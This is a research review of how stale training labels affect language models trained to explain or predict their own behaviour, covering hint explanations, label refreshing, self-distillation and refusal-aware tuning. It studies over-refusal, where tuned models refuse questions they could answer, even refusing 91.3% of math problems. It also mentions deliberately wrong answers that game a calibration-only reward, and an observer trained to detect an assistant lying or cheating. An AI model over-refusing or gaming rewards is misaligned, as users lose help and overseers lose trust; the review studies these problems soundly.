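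The evidence is weaker for the answer without the hint, which the explanation has to state. Patches that moved this answer also moved the explanation from "would change" to "would not change", but not the reverse. The effects were about half as large, and Guo and colleagues have no explanation for the asymmetry.

### How much drift and error coupling can survive

Guo and colleagues proposed that coupling depends on agreement between the training labels and the model's behaviour at each step. They tested this on the hint task by varying that agreement in several ways.

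One experiment varied the penalty weight λ over five orders of magnitude. Self overtook Orig at about 0.005, a two-hundredth of the weight in the main experiments, and stayed ahead at every larger value. The model's behaviour also matched the snapshot's much more closely from about that point. A light penalty is therefore enough, at least on this task, but the experiment can't show whether the model has to stay close to the snapshot itself or only to the labels.

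**Fresh labels with deliberate errors.** To separate the two, Guo and colleagues regenerated the labels from the current model at every gradient step and replaced some with random wrong ones. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were correct, but both scores collapsed at 60% and below. The model's behaviour matched the snapshot's on only about half of the questions throughout, so coupling did not require the model to stay close to its original behaviour.

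**Another model's labels.** They also replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with labels describing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the penalty still kept Qwen's behaviour close to where it started. The labels for the two models agree on only 53% of questions. Even when every label described Llama, the trained Qwen's explanations fitted its own current behaviour better than they fitted Llama's or the original Qwen's. But they were less accurate. The Self score fell from 88% with Qwen's labels to 69% with Llama's.

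The last result is hard to square with a general threshold of 70%. It also conflicts with the run that had no penalty, as a comparison of four runs shows:

| Labels used in training | KL penalty | Approximate agreement with current behaviour | Explanations fit best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting Qwen | Yes | 86% | Current Qwen |
| Starting Qwen | No | 54% | Starting Qwen |
| Llama | Yes | 55% | Current Qwen |
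| Current Qwen, with random errors | Yes | 60% | Neither, as both scores collapse |

The first three agreement figures are Behavioral Match scores, so the share of correct labels may be somewhat higher. Even so, the second and third runs had similar agreement but opposite results. Agreement alone therefore can't explain when coupling appears.

The source of the errors may explain the difference. At the start of training, Qwen's weights already contain everything needed to reproduce the snapshot's answers. If nothing prevents Qwen's ordinary answers from changing, they can drift while its explanations keep using the old computation. Qwen has no such ready-made way to produce Llama's answers, so its own answers remain the best available guide to the labels. The experiments don't directly test this conjecture. A run on Llama's labels with no penalty would help separate the effect of the penalty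 from that of the label source.

#### The threshold and the theory of label noise

The collapse at 60% agreement is also far above the level at which the simple theory of label noise predicts trouble. An explanation in the hint task names one of four letters and says whether the answer would change, so there are eight possible labels. The 1/K limit for evenly spread errors is therefore 12.5%. At 60% agreement, each of the seven wrong labels would appear less than 6% of the time.

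Part of the discrepancy comes from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Guo and colleagues ran this experiment at 0.00005, five times their usual rate, because at the usual rate noisy labels did little damage to the explanations even when agreement was low. The theory predicts this, since averaging out random errors takes many examples, and with large steps the latest batch has too much influence for the errors to cancel. The 70% threshold applies to one model on one task at an unusually high learning rate, so it can't be assumed to be a general safety limit.

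Random errors are also a poor substitute for the errors in stale labels, which follow the snapshot's behaviour. The experiments with weaker penalties are closer to a real training run in this respect. At low values of λ, the labels were stale rather than random, and the explanations described the old model.

### Behaviour learned from other training

The drift in these experiments is mostly a side effect of explanation training. Developers would more often combine explanation training with other training meant to change the model, so Guo and colleagues mixed the two.

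First, they wrote multiple-choice questions about invented science, such as which "microphase label" the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen". They trained the model to give particular answers to these questions, and continued to train it on explanations for the ordinary exam questions. Although the model received no explanations for the invented questions, it explained its answers to them with 90.5% accuracy. A model that had only the explanation training predicted those answers no better than chance.

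On another set of invented questions the model had never seen, its explanations were right 79.8% of the time. The model had no knowledge to draw on for these questions, so it followed the hint when there was one, and its answers without a hint were spread almost evenly across the four options. Guessing what it would have answered without the hint would make an explanation right about 25% of the time. To do much better, the model had to work out that answer. This is probably the strongest evidence that it had learned a general method, because no stored label or trained answer existed for these questions.

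The second test used more realistic data. Guo and colleagues combined the hint task with ordinary chatbot conversations, or with conversations rewritten to sound warmer, a change known to increase sycophancy. They combined the refusal task with general web text, or with blunt refusals of harmful requests. All four mixtures changed the model's behaviour despite the penalty, and the Self score remained higher than the Orig score in each. The trained models also explained their new behaviour better than a model trained without the extra data could, so their explanations had changed with their behaviour.

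If this holds more widely, a developer could add a fixed set of explanations to a training run and ask the model at the end how its behaviour had changed. But the model may be unable to report a kind of change that never appears in the labels. In the refusal data, the stated role almost never affected whether the model refused in a way that produced the label "would change to refusal", and the model never learned to give that answer. If later training made such cases common, the model's explanations would probably miss them.

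### Results that the agreement hypothesis does not explain

Guo and colleagues report two further experiments that count against their hypothesis. In the first, they tried six learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001. Higher rates made the model drift further from the snapshot, which should have weakened coupling. Instead, there was no coupling at the lowest rate, and the gap in favour of Self over Orig grew as the rate increased.

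More drift can widen the gap, however, without strengthening the coupling between the model's explanations and its behaviour. The gap equals the share of questions where the old and new labels disagree, multiplied by how much more often the explanation matches the new label than the old one on those questions. Suppose the explanation matches the new label on 79% of those questions and the old label on 21%, a lead of 58 points. If the labels disagree on 15% of all questions, the gap is about 9 points. If they disagree on 40%, it is about 23 points, although the model is no better at tracking its own behaviour.

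This doesn't support the hypothesis, which predicts that the gap will close or reverse at high drift, as it did without the penalty. Guo and colleagues suggest that large steps may push the model to reuse the computation behind its answers when it explains them. The explanations also became less accurate on both scores at higher learning rates. The usual rate of 0.00001 generally gave the most accurate explanations, so a developer would have no reason to raise it just to widen the gap. According to the abstract of the conference version, coupling occurs "only when" the labels remain similar enough to the model's behaviour. That is a stronger claim than Guo and colleagues' experiments support.

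The second experiment used LoRA. At ranks of 80 or below, Self was no higher than Orig and sometimes slightly lower. Self exceeded Orig at rank 96, and the gap grew up to rank 256, the highest tested. Behaviour also drifted at the low ranks, but the explanations did not change to match. Perhaps a small adapter can't learn the connection between answers and explanations. A developer who chooses a low rank to keep stale labels accurate may lose the effect that makes some staleness tolerable.

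### Narrow tasks and broader self-reports

Each model in these experiments learned a single task, with one known cue and a fixed form of answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue that success with planted hints may be weak evidence about explanations in general. They cite a method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points with hints, but by only 2 points on a more general set of benchmark questions. That method trained the model's written reasoning instead of a separate explanation, so the comparison is indirect.

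Karvonen and colleagues built more varied labels from real conversations. An AI investigator looks for surprising behaviour, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour then occurs. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, and renaming two parameters cut this to 1 in 30. They trained models to predict the effects of such edits, and the models also improved on hint questions that were not part of their training. A fixed dataset of this kind might be less affected by drift than the hint labels are, because it leaves out edits with intermediate effects, where a little drift could flip the label. An edit counts as changing the behaviour only if the behaviour's frequency shifts by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect only if the shift is 15 points or less.

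In the same work, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on labels about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. This casts doubt on whether the self-descriptions come from a model's access to its own computation. If a model gains nothing from that access, its explanations are less likely to follow its behaviour as it changes. Li and colleagues found the opposite result with the same two models on hints, and nobody has yet explained the difference. The coupling between explanations and behaviour may depend on tasks where the model can quickly work out the answer it would have given.

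*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) does not rely on coupling. It trains a separate "observer" role within Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about the assistant, such as whether it lied or cheated on a coding task. The labels come from the original assistant, so they would go out of date if the assistant changed during training. To prevent this, the researchers alternate the observer's training with steps that pull the assistant's answers back toward the original model's. These steps serve the same purpose as the KL penalty, and they matter more here if the LoRA results carry over, because the observer is trained with a rank-32 adapter.

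On five kinds of misbehaviour, the observer scored 0.907 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means perfectly separating good transcripts from bad ones. Two larger models trained on the same labels scored 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests that access to the assistant's own computation can help with broader questions than those about hints. But the transcripts in this test came from the assistant as it was before the observer's training, so 0.907 is closer to an Orig score than to a Self score.

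## Experiments on how often to regenerate targets

Zeng and colleagues tested whether regenerating labels is worthwhile for models trained with LoRA and concluded that it isn't. Their data support this conclusion for short runs, with some caveats.

### Refreshing labels for self-prediction

Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to estimate the probability that an edit to a prompt would change its answer. The first labels came from the model before fine-tuning. Every 30, 62 or 125 steps of supervised fine-tuning, they drew 100 or 1,000 training records, ran the current model on the original and edited prompts, and replaced the old labels. They tried targets with only the probability and targets that also included the model's responses to both prompts, which could go out of date too.

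Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that the model rates an edit that changes the answer above one that doesn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on targets with full responses gave 0.731 without refreshing and between 0.718 and 0.725 with it. Training on targets with only a number gave 0.667 without refreshing and between 0.633 and 0.693 with it, with no clear pattern. Refreshing the labels added 25–60% to the running time. Zeng and colleagues judged that the model had drifted too little after about 250 steps for new labels to differ much from the old ones.

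Even the gain from 0.667 to 0.693 is doubtful, because in a separate comparison the same kind of target averaged 0.708 over five random seeds with no refreshing.

However, the mean squared error fell in all eleven refreshed runs that finished, from 0.217 to between 0.209 and 0.214 for the targets with full responses, and from 0.290 to between 0.223 and 0.281 for the others. Zeng and colleagues treat this as a secondary measure, but it can reveal a problem that ROC-AUC doesn't. If training makes a model more resistant to edits in general, every old probability is too high, but the probabilities may still rank the edits correctly. Refreshing might have corrected the level of the probabilities without improving their order.

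Most of the schedules also replaced few labels. The corpus had 19,840 rows, with 15% held out for validation, so one pass through the rest took about 130 steps at a batch size of 128. Most runs did best after two passes. By then, the schedules that refreshed 100 records at a time had replaced at most 5% of the labels, and the one that refreshed 1,000 records every 125 steps had replaced at most 12%. Refreshing 1,000 records every 30 steps could have replaced nearly half. That schedule gave the best result for number-only targets, but the matching run with full responses hit a time limit.

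The reinforcement learning (RL) results were worse and are harder to explain. ROC-AUC peaked at 0.700 without refreshing. Refreshing 100 records every 6, 12 or 23 steps lowered the peak to between 0.577 and 0.665, and refreshing 500 lowered it to between 0.506 and 0.538, close to guessing. If the model's behaviour had barely changed, the new labels should have been nearly the same as the old ones and done little harm. Either RL changed the model's behaviour much more than supervised fine-tuning did, or the new labels contained errors, perhaps from sampling too few completions.

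Zeng and colleagues also tested some of these models on a broader benchmark, which takes its labels from the behaviour of the model under test. Scores measure improvement over a simple guess based on the model's overall behaviour. The best RL run with refreshing scored 0.039, compared with 0.037 and 0.070 for two RL runs without it. With supervised fine-tuning, refreshing helped on the task used for training: the refreshed model scored 0.047 above the untrained model, while the unrefreshed one scored 0.066 below it. But the refreshed model did worse on average across all the tasks, partly because both fine-tuned models produced gibberish when asked other kinds of question.

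For a short LoRA run, a developer can probably skip refreshing the targets if the model only has to rank edits. The case for skipping is weaker if the probabilities themselves matter. The finding also may not apply to full fine-tuning, which changed behaviour much more in the hint experiments.

Zeng and colleagues made an exception for one task, in which the model edits a prompt in a way it expects to change its own answer. Nobody can label such an edit before the model writes it, so the training program tests each one during the run. This keeps the samples current, but the labels are current only if the latest version of the model also answers the edited prompt.

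### Rebuilding the data between rounds

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) regenerate the whole dataset before each round of training. They want a model's written reasoning to reveal what influenced its answer. The model answers a question that includes a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and then answers the same question without the cue. A second language model, the simulator, reads the first answer and its reasoning and predicts the second answer. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. Like a hint label, this verdict can become false if training changes what the model answers without the cue.

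Most experiments use 1,000 training questions and up to six rounds. For questions with cues, each round makes five passes through the data. When a piece of reasoning is unfaithful, a copy of the untrained model rewrites it, with up to ten attempts to satisfy the simulator. Hase and Potts use the untrained model because training makes the model worse at rewriting. An old snapshot is the better choice for this step because the step requires good text rather than a description of the current model.

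The training data also includes the model's own answers to questions without the cue, enough to cover 80% of those questions. In a second version of the method, which replaces the cues with varied questions written by a language model, the figure is 20%. Like the KL penalty in the hint experiments, these examples help keep the model's answers stable while its explanations improve. Because the examples come from the latest model, they limit drift within a round, but drift can still accumulate from one round to the next.

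With cues, the method raised the simulator's score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. The score combines how often the simulator detects a cue's influence with how often it avoids false alarms. On one dataset, it detected 87% of cases after training, up from 12%, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. A simulator given only the answers did about as well after training as before, so the improvement came mostly from the reasoning. The experiments tested the whole method, including the rewriting, so these gains can't be credited to fresh data alone.

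The choice of rewards can also change the behaviour that the training target describes. Reasoning earns a reward of 5 if it leads the simulator to the right prediction when the answer alone would have misled it. This usually happens only when the cue changed the model's answer, so a larger reward for these cases trains the model both to admit the influence and to be influenced. Hase and Potts report that values above 5 can make the model follow cues more often and lower values less often, so they chose 5 to keep the rate roughly constant. Regenerating the data wouldn't prevent such a shift, because it only makes the labels fit the new behaviour.

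Even without training, two sampled answers from the main model to the same question disagreed 4% of the time. If a developer regenerates a set of labels and a few percent of them change, the cause may be this sampling noise rather than drift.

### Reward models that change with the policy

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so that RL can reward good steps as well as correct final answers. A common way to label a step is to have a snapshot of the policy finish the solution several times and record how often it succeeds. Like a confidence label, this label goes out of date as the policy improves, and RL then discourages steps that now work well.

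*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) avoids these completions by training a language model as the reward model, using only labels for whether whole answers are correct. The reward for a token yₜ is

rₜ = β log [π_φ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)]

where π_φ is the reward model, π_ref is a reference model and β sets the scale. A token that the reward model considers twice as probable as the reference model does earns about 0.69β.

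PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues (2025), keeps updating this reward model during RL. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the reward model scores the current batch of solutions at each iteration, and that training it requires only the outcomes. Updating it takes fairly little extra compute because RL has already produced the solutions and checked their answers. Cui and colleagues compared this with a frozen reward model, which became less accurate as the policy changed. The problem was sample staleness, because the frozen model's training labels were still correct but it was scoring solutions unlike those in its training data.

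*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) also updates the reference. It compares the reward model with the previous snapshot of the policy, so a step gets a large reward only if the policy doesn't yet take it often enough. With a fixed reference, the policy could keep getting rewards for steps it had already learned.

### Self-distillation and the age of the teacher

Two older systems show that a stale target can either help or hurt. In deep Q-learning, a network learns to estimate the future reward of each action in a game, and its training targets include its own estimates for the next situation. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) computed those estimates with a separate target network, a copy of the main network updated only every 10,000 steps. The average score on Breakout was 317 with the target network and 241 without it. Staleness hurt REALM (Guu, Lee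 and colleagues, 2020), a system that learns to find documents while it learns to answer questions. REALM searched an index built with an earlier version of the model, and accuracy fell from 38.2% to 28.7% when the index was 30 times as stale.

Developers of language models face a similar choice in on-policy self-distillation. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes the basic method. The student model writes an answer to a problem. The teacher, a copy of the same model that also sees the solution, reads the answer and gives a probability for every possible next token at each point. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

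Updating the teacher requires only copying weights, because it has to score every new answer anyway. The interval therefore has little effect on cost, and developers can choose it for stability. A frozen teacher stays at the starting model, while a current teacher always has the student's latest weights. A third option is a moving average:

φ ← (1 − α)φ + αθ

φ denotes the teacher's weights and θ the student's. With α = 0.05, the teacher is on average about 20 steps behind the student.

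**Training often fails when the teacher is a copy of the current student.** In *Vision-OPD* (2026), which trains models to see fine detail in images, accuracy collapsed to near zero with a current teacher, but averaged 79.40 with a frozen teacher and 79.68 with a moving-average teacher (α = 0.05). *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) also found that training diverged with a current teacher, as small random changes in the student passed to the teacher and back. *D-OPSD* (2026) reports the same kind of collapse in an image generator.

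These failures can occur even though a current teacher gives the freshest possible targets. The teacher's probabilities are used as a guide to what the model should do, whereas a fresh hint label measures what the model does. If the student develops an undesirable behaviour, a current teacher has it too and no longer corrects it. This resembles the positive-feedback case in the theory of repeated retraining, where updating more often doesn't help.

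The evidence on frozen and averaged teachers is divided. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a frozen teacher was stable but consistently did worse than an averaged one, because it didn't reflect what the student had learned. *VISD* (2026), which trains models to reason about video, got the best final reward with an averaged teacher. A teacher copied from the student every ten steps disrupted training more sharply.

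*PE-OPSD* (2026), another study of image generation, found that a frozen teacher did as well as a slow-average teacher early on but reached a lower ceiling. The slow average kept 99.9% of the teacher's weights at each step, so after 500 steps it was still about 61% the starting model, and much closer to a frozen teacher than to the current student. Keeping 99% gave slightly worse results, and keeping 90% seriously damaged the images.

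*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found the opposite for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A frozen teacher did better than an averaged teacher with α = 0.05. The averaged teacher made answers shorter and reduced performance further. A teacher that knows the solution doesn't need hesitation words like "wait" and "maybe", and as Robert and Qader explain, it discourages them even though the student needs them to work through a problem. Updating the teacher from the more confident student then makes the teacher even more confident.

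An average probably helps when the student is gaining skills that the teacher can pass on, and hurts when the training signal has a bias that builds up. An α of 0.05 gave a small gain in *Vision-OPD* and a loss here, so a developer can't choose the rate without considering the task.

#### A sweep of refresh intervals

The most detailed comparison of schedules is in *When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions for 100 steps and copied the student's weights to the teacher at intervals of 1 to 50 steps. With an interval of one, responses grew past 8,000 tokens by step 10 and the run had to stop. With an interval of two, accuracy was 22.5%. Intervals from 3 to 20 gave between 59.6% and 67.3%, with no clear trend, and an interval of 50 gave 75.5%. A frozen teacher reached 69.7%, better than every interval of 20 or less.

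Guo, Bi and colleagues conclude that keeping a teacher completely fixed between updates matters more than its age. Their main evidence is that a moving-average teacher did worse than the teacher on the 50-step schedule, which reached 71.3% accuracy, although both had the same average age. But the moving average beat the 20-step schedule, which also kept the teacher fixed between updates and reached 62.9%. They tested the model at step 100, so only the copy made at step 50 could have affected the 50-step result. That makes the result better evidence about making one update than about updating regularly.

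In longer runs of 300 steps, the 50-step schedule failed. Accuracy fell from 74.4% at step 187 to zero at step 189 and never recovered. Guo, Bi and colleagues trace the failure to step 150, when the schedule copied a student whose outputs had become unusually random and made it the new standard. The 50-step schedule collapsed with all three random seeds in both chemistry and biology, but not in physics or a task about using software tools.

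They then updated the teacher only if enough steps had passed, the student's average reward had risen since the last update, and its longest responses weren't too long compared with its average response. In chemistry, the teacher changed at steps 45, 85 and 130 and then stayed fixed, because the reward never rose enough for another update. Final accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 72.5% for a teacher frozen from the start and 71.3% for a moving average. Removing the reward condition led to six updates and a collapse at step 218. In biology, the advantage over the moving average was smaller, at 48.5% compared with 47.1%.

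A conditional schedule could also suit explanation labels, but it would need a different condition. A rising reward shows that a student may be a better teacher, but it doesn't show that labels about the student's behaviour are out of date. A developer could relabel a small random sample at intervals and regenerate the full set only when more labels have changed than sampling noise would explain. None of these experiments tested this approach.

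| Study and target | Refresh schedule | Cost | Drift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, self-prediction with supervised fine-tuning | 100 or 1,000 labels every 30, 62 or 125 steps | 25–60% more running time | Judged too small to matter after about 250 steps | No consistent gain in ranking, but lower squared error |
| Zeng and colleagues, self-prediction with RL | 100 or 500 labels every 6, 12 or 23 steps | New completions for each label | Unclear | ROC-AUC fell from 0.700 to between 0.506 and 0.665 |
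| Hase and Potts, faithful reasoning about cues | All data before each of up to six rounds | New answers, predictions and rewrites each round | Answers stayed about as predictable | Gain of 31–48 points from the whole method |
| Cui and colleagues, step rewards | Reward model updated at every iteration | Extra training on solutions RL already produced | Enough to make a frozen reward model less accurate | Updated model stayed more accurate |
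| Guo, Bi and colleagues, self-distillation for 100 steps | Teacher copied every 1 to 50 steps | Copying weights | Average student–teacher KL of 0.005 at the 50-step interval | 75.5% at 50 steps, 69.7% with a frozen teacher, failure at one or two steps |
| Guo, Bi and colleagues, self-distillation for 300 steps | Every 50 steps, or three conditional updates | Copying weights | Unusually random outputs just before the harmful update | Collapse at 50 steps, 80.6% with conditional updates |

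## Studies of labels for what the model knows

Refusal-aware tuning teaches a language model to say "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer. A developer asks the starting model every question in a training set, keeps the correct answer as the target where the model got it right, and uses "I don't know" as the target for the rest. The developer then fine-tunes the starting model on these targets. Each "I don't know" target is based on what the starting model couldn't answer, so it can go out of date if the model becomes able to answer the question during tuning.

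Models tuned in this way tend to refuse questions they used to answer correctly, a problem known as over-refusal. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues in which refusal tuning cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%. Zhu and colleagues were the first to state clearly that stale labels might be a cause, and they call the mismatch between an old label and the model's new knowledge "dynamic conflict". Stale labels are all wrong in the same direction, which makes them more harmful than random errors. In static conflict, similar questions have opposite labels from the start, which could cause over-refusal even if the model's knowledge never changed.

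### Rehearsal training

Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, uses a short trial fine-tune to predict which refusal labels will turn false:

1. Measure the starting model's correctness on every question. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this is the probability the model gives to the right option. For TriviaQA, it is the share of ten sampled answers that are right.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers almost perfectly, using the correct answers as targets.
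3. Measure correctness again with the copy, and calculate the change for each question.
4. Among the questions that first scored below 0.5, drop those whose score did not fall.
5. Give "I don't know" labels to the remaining questions on which the starting model was least certain. Add one confidently known question for every four refusals, and fine-tune the starting model on the mixture.

The printed formula for step 3 subtracts the starting model's certainty from the copy's correctness. This appears to be a misprint, because the appendix defines the quantity as a difference in correctness.

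The rehearsal uses familiar questions because Zhu and colleagues expect fine-tuning mostly to activate knowledge a model already has. But the rehearsal data contains no refusals, while refusals make up four-fifths of the final training set, so the model may change differently in the final run.

Llama-3-8B initially scored below 0.5 on 5,175 MMLU questions. Its scores improved on between 63% and 69% of them, depending on the number of rehearsal examples. On TriviaQA, it initially scored below 0.5 on 42,457 questions. Its scores improved on about 12% of these after rehearsals of up to 3,000 examples, and on 22.5% after a rehearsal of 8,000.

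These figures probably overstate how many labels turned false. A question whose score rises from 0.02 to 0.05 counts as improved, although the model still doesn't know the answer. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many questions rose above 0.5. In their data, only 9–23% of the MMLU questions that started at 0.5 or above improved. Rehearsal may only have made the model less sure of its choices, which would raise low probabilities and lower high ones without teaching it anything. Sampling noise also affects the TriviaQA figures. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, a second set of ten answers will contain more correct answers than the first about 40% of the time, even without training.

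### Whether dropping the labels reduces over-refusal

Zhu and colleagues judge models by a Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS), which simplifies to

THS = C − W × (C₀/W₀)

C and W are the percentages of questions the tuned model answers correctly and wrongly, and C₀ and W₀ are the starting model's percentages. For Llama-3 on MMLU, C₀/W₀ is about 2, so each extra error cancels out about two extra correct answers. Refusing a question therefore raises the expected THS if the model has less than about a two-in-three chance of getting it right. This means a model can improve its THS by refusing many questions it would usually answer correctly.

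The fairest test of the drift filter compares CRaFT with a version that skips the rehearsal but still selects questions by certainty. ARC-c contains science exam questions, and Natural Questions contains search engine queries.

| Model and test | Correct without filter | Correct with filter | THS without filter | THS with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, MMLU | 39.7% | 43.9% | 13.0 | 12.5 |
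| Llama-2, ARC-c | 51.4% | 54.7% | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-2, TriviaQA | 45.2% | 38.5% | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| Llama-2, Natural Questions | 21.2% | 15.8% | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3, MMLU | 57.5% | 53.3% | 27.2 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3, ARC-c | 75.8% | 74.1% | 13.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3, TriviaQA | 49.1% | 43.5% | 12.8 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3, Natural Questions | 22.3% | 19.0% | −5.8 | 0.4 |

The filter raised THS in six of the eight comparisons, but the model gave fewer correct answers in all six. In the other two, THS fell and the model gave more correct answers. On MMLU, the filter increased Llama-3's refusals from about 27% to 37% of questions, whereas a fix for over-refusal should make the model answer more of the questions it can get right.

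On MMLU, Llama-3 answered 63.9% of questions correctly and 21.6% wrongly after plain refusal tuning, compared with 53.3% and 9.6% after CRaFT. Some developers would accept fewer correct answers to more than halve the errors, but the result is weak evidence that stale labels caused the over-refusal, or that removing them fixed it.

The large gain for Llama-3 on MMLU may also depend on the settings. With 200 rehearsal examples instead of 1,000, THS was 27.7, barely above the 27.2 without the filter. The stated recipe uses 4,000 refusal labels, but judging by the drift figures, only about 1,600 questions passed the filter, so the versions with and without the filter may have trained on different numbers of refusals.

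*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran both methods on newer models, using questions that require facts from several documents. CRaFT's average THS was slightly below that of R-Tuning, the plain method, on Llama-3.1-8B (35.8 against 37.7) and far above it on Qwen2.5-7B (21.2 against −7.5). The study counts a refusal as correct if the documents lack the necessary evidence, so all other refusals are over-refusals. By subtraction, CRaFT wrongly refused about 33% of questions on each model, while R-Tuning wrongly refused 26% on Llama and 20% on Qwen. As in the earlier results, CRaFT made fewer errors than R-Tuning but over-refused more.

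### Other explanations for over-refusal

The next method from much the same team, *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), drops rehearsal training. It chooses and weights refusal examples by their gradients, the changes each example would make to the model's weights. GRAIT scored higher than CRaFT on THS in seven of eight comparisons, although it treats the training process as static. The team also found that examples which strongly taught the model to refuse unknown questions tended to teach it to refuse known ones too (correlation 0.886). This spillover would occur even if every label stayed correct. The team concluded that over-refusal can be reduced but not eliminated.

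Refusals can spread to questions unlike those used in training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied R-Tuning to factual questions and then tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model refused 91.3% of them, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Stale labels on individual facts can't easily explain this, because the mathematics problems were not in the training data.

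An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, blame labels that were unreliable from the start. A lucky guess can make an unknown question look known, and a badly formatted answer can make a known question look unknown. Their method trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to separate known from unknown questions, and keeps only the 25% of questions farthest from the classifier's boundary. On TriviaQA, this raised a combined score for answering and refusing from 74.4 to 77.1 for Llama-3-8B, and from 75.0 to 77.6 for Qwen3-8B.

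The gain doesn't rule out drift, because the questions nearest the boundary are also those whose labels are likely to become false first. The evaluation can also go out of date. An and colleagues sort test questions into known and unknown by the starting model's answers, and their scoring has no category for an unknown question that the tuned model now answers correctly.

### Fixed labels and live rewards

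Wei and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether snapshot labels hurt. Their reinforcement learning method gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Each update compares several answers to the same question from the current model, so the incentive to refuse changes as the model learns, without anyone relabelling the question. Suppose eight attempts produce two correct answers, five wrong ones and a refusal. The average reward is −0.375, so the update encourages refusal. If the model later produces five correct answers, two wrong ones and a refusal, the average is 0.375 and the update discourages refusal.

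The researchers then added fixed labels. They sampled 256 answers to each question from the starting model and marked the question as beyond its knowledge if every answer was wrong. On those questions, a refusal scored 1 and any other response scored −1, which penalised the model even for a correct answer it had learned during training.

Across four benchmarks, the fixed labels lowered average truthfulness, defined as the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the "static nature of knowledge probing". The average figures fit this explanation, because errors barely changed while correct answers fell by about two points. The results on CRAG, the benchmark used for training, fit it less well. The refusal rate there stayed at about 24% and errors rose from 19.4% to 21.9%, whereas stale refusal labels should have increased refusals.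 Wei and colleagues don't report how many labels had become false, so the cause is uncertain.

The same labels raised average truthfulness from 4.5 to 11.7 when the basic reward treated refusals and wrong answers alike. Under that reward alone, refusing never scored higher than answering. Partly outdated labels can therefore be better than none, even if they are worse than a reward that adapts to the current model.

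### Self-assessment after the model learns

Refusal labels affect what a model answers, but a developer may only want the model to judge whether it could answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested whether such judgements keep up with new knowledge. They trained seven models on facts, without examples of self-assessment. All seven became more accurate, but six became worse at telling which questions they could answer. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while its ROC-AUC for self-assessment fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to guessing. Retraining the model on self-assessment after the training on facts raised its ROC-AUC to 0.790 and kept nearly all the gain in accuracy.

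The coupling between explanations and behaviour seen in the hint experiments did not appear here. One likely reason is that Guo and colleagues trained the explanations throughout, so training favoured keeping the two connected.

Fu and colleagues save several checkpoints while a model learns facts, and label every question separately for each checkpoint. They then freeze the checkpoints and train a shared set of additional weights to predict which questions each checkpoint can answer. A question may be labelled "no" for an early checkpoint and "yes" for a later one. Both labels are correct, so the prediction has to depend on the checkpoint's current knowledge instead of a memorised list of hard questions. The method requires a full set of answers from every checkpoint.

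### Scoring confidence on the current answer

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid stored labels altogether. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and then states its confidence q, between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.8 earns 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.64.

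If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore gets the most reward on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true chance that it is right. If training raises that chance, the best confidence to report rises too. The label is always up to date because the program scores the answer the current model just gave.

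The correctness term also stops the model from giving worse answers to make its success easier to predict. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn of this problem in earlier methods that reward only calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, while accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On six other datasets, the gap was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 without it. Damani and colleagues suggest that adjusting to a moving success rate might make confidence generalise better, but they didn't isolate this effect from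 the other differences between the methods.

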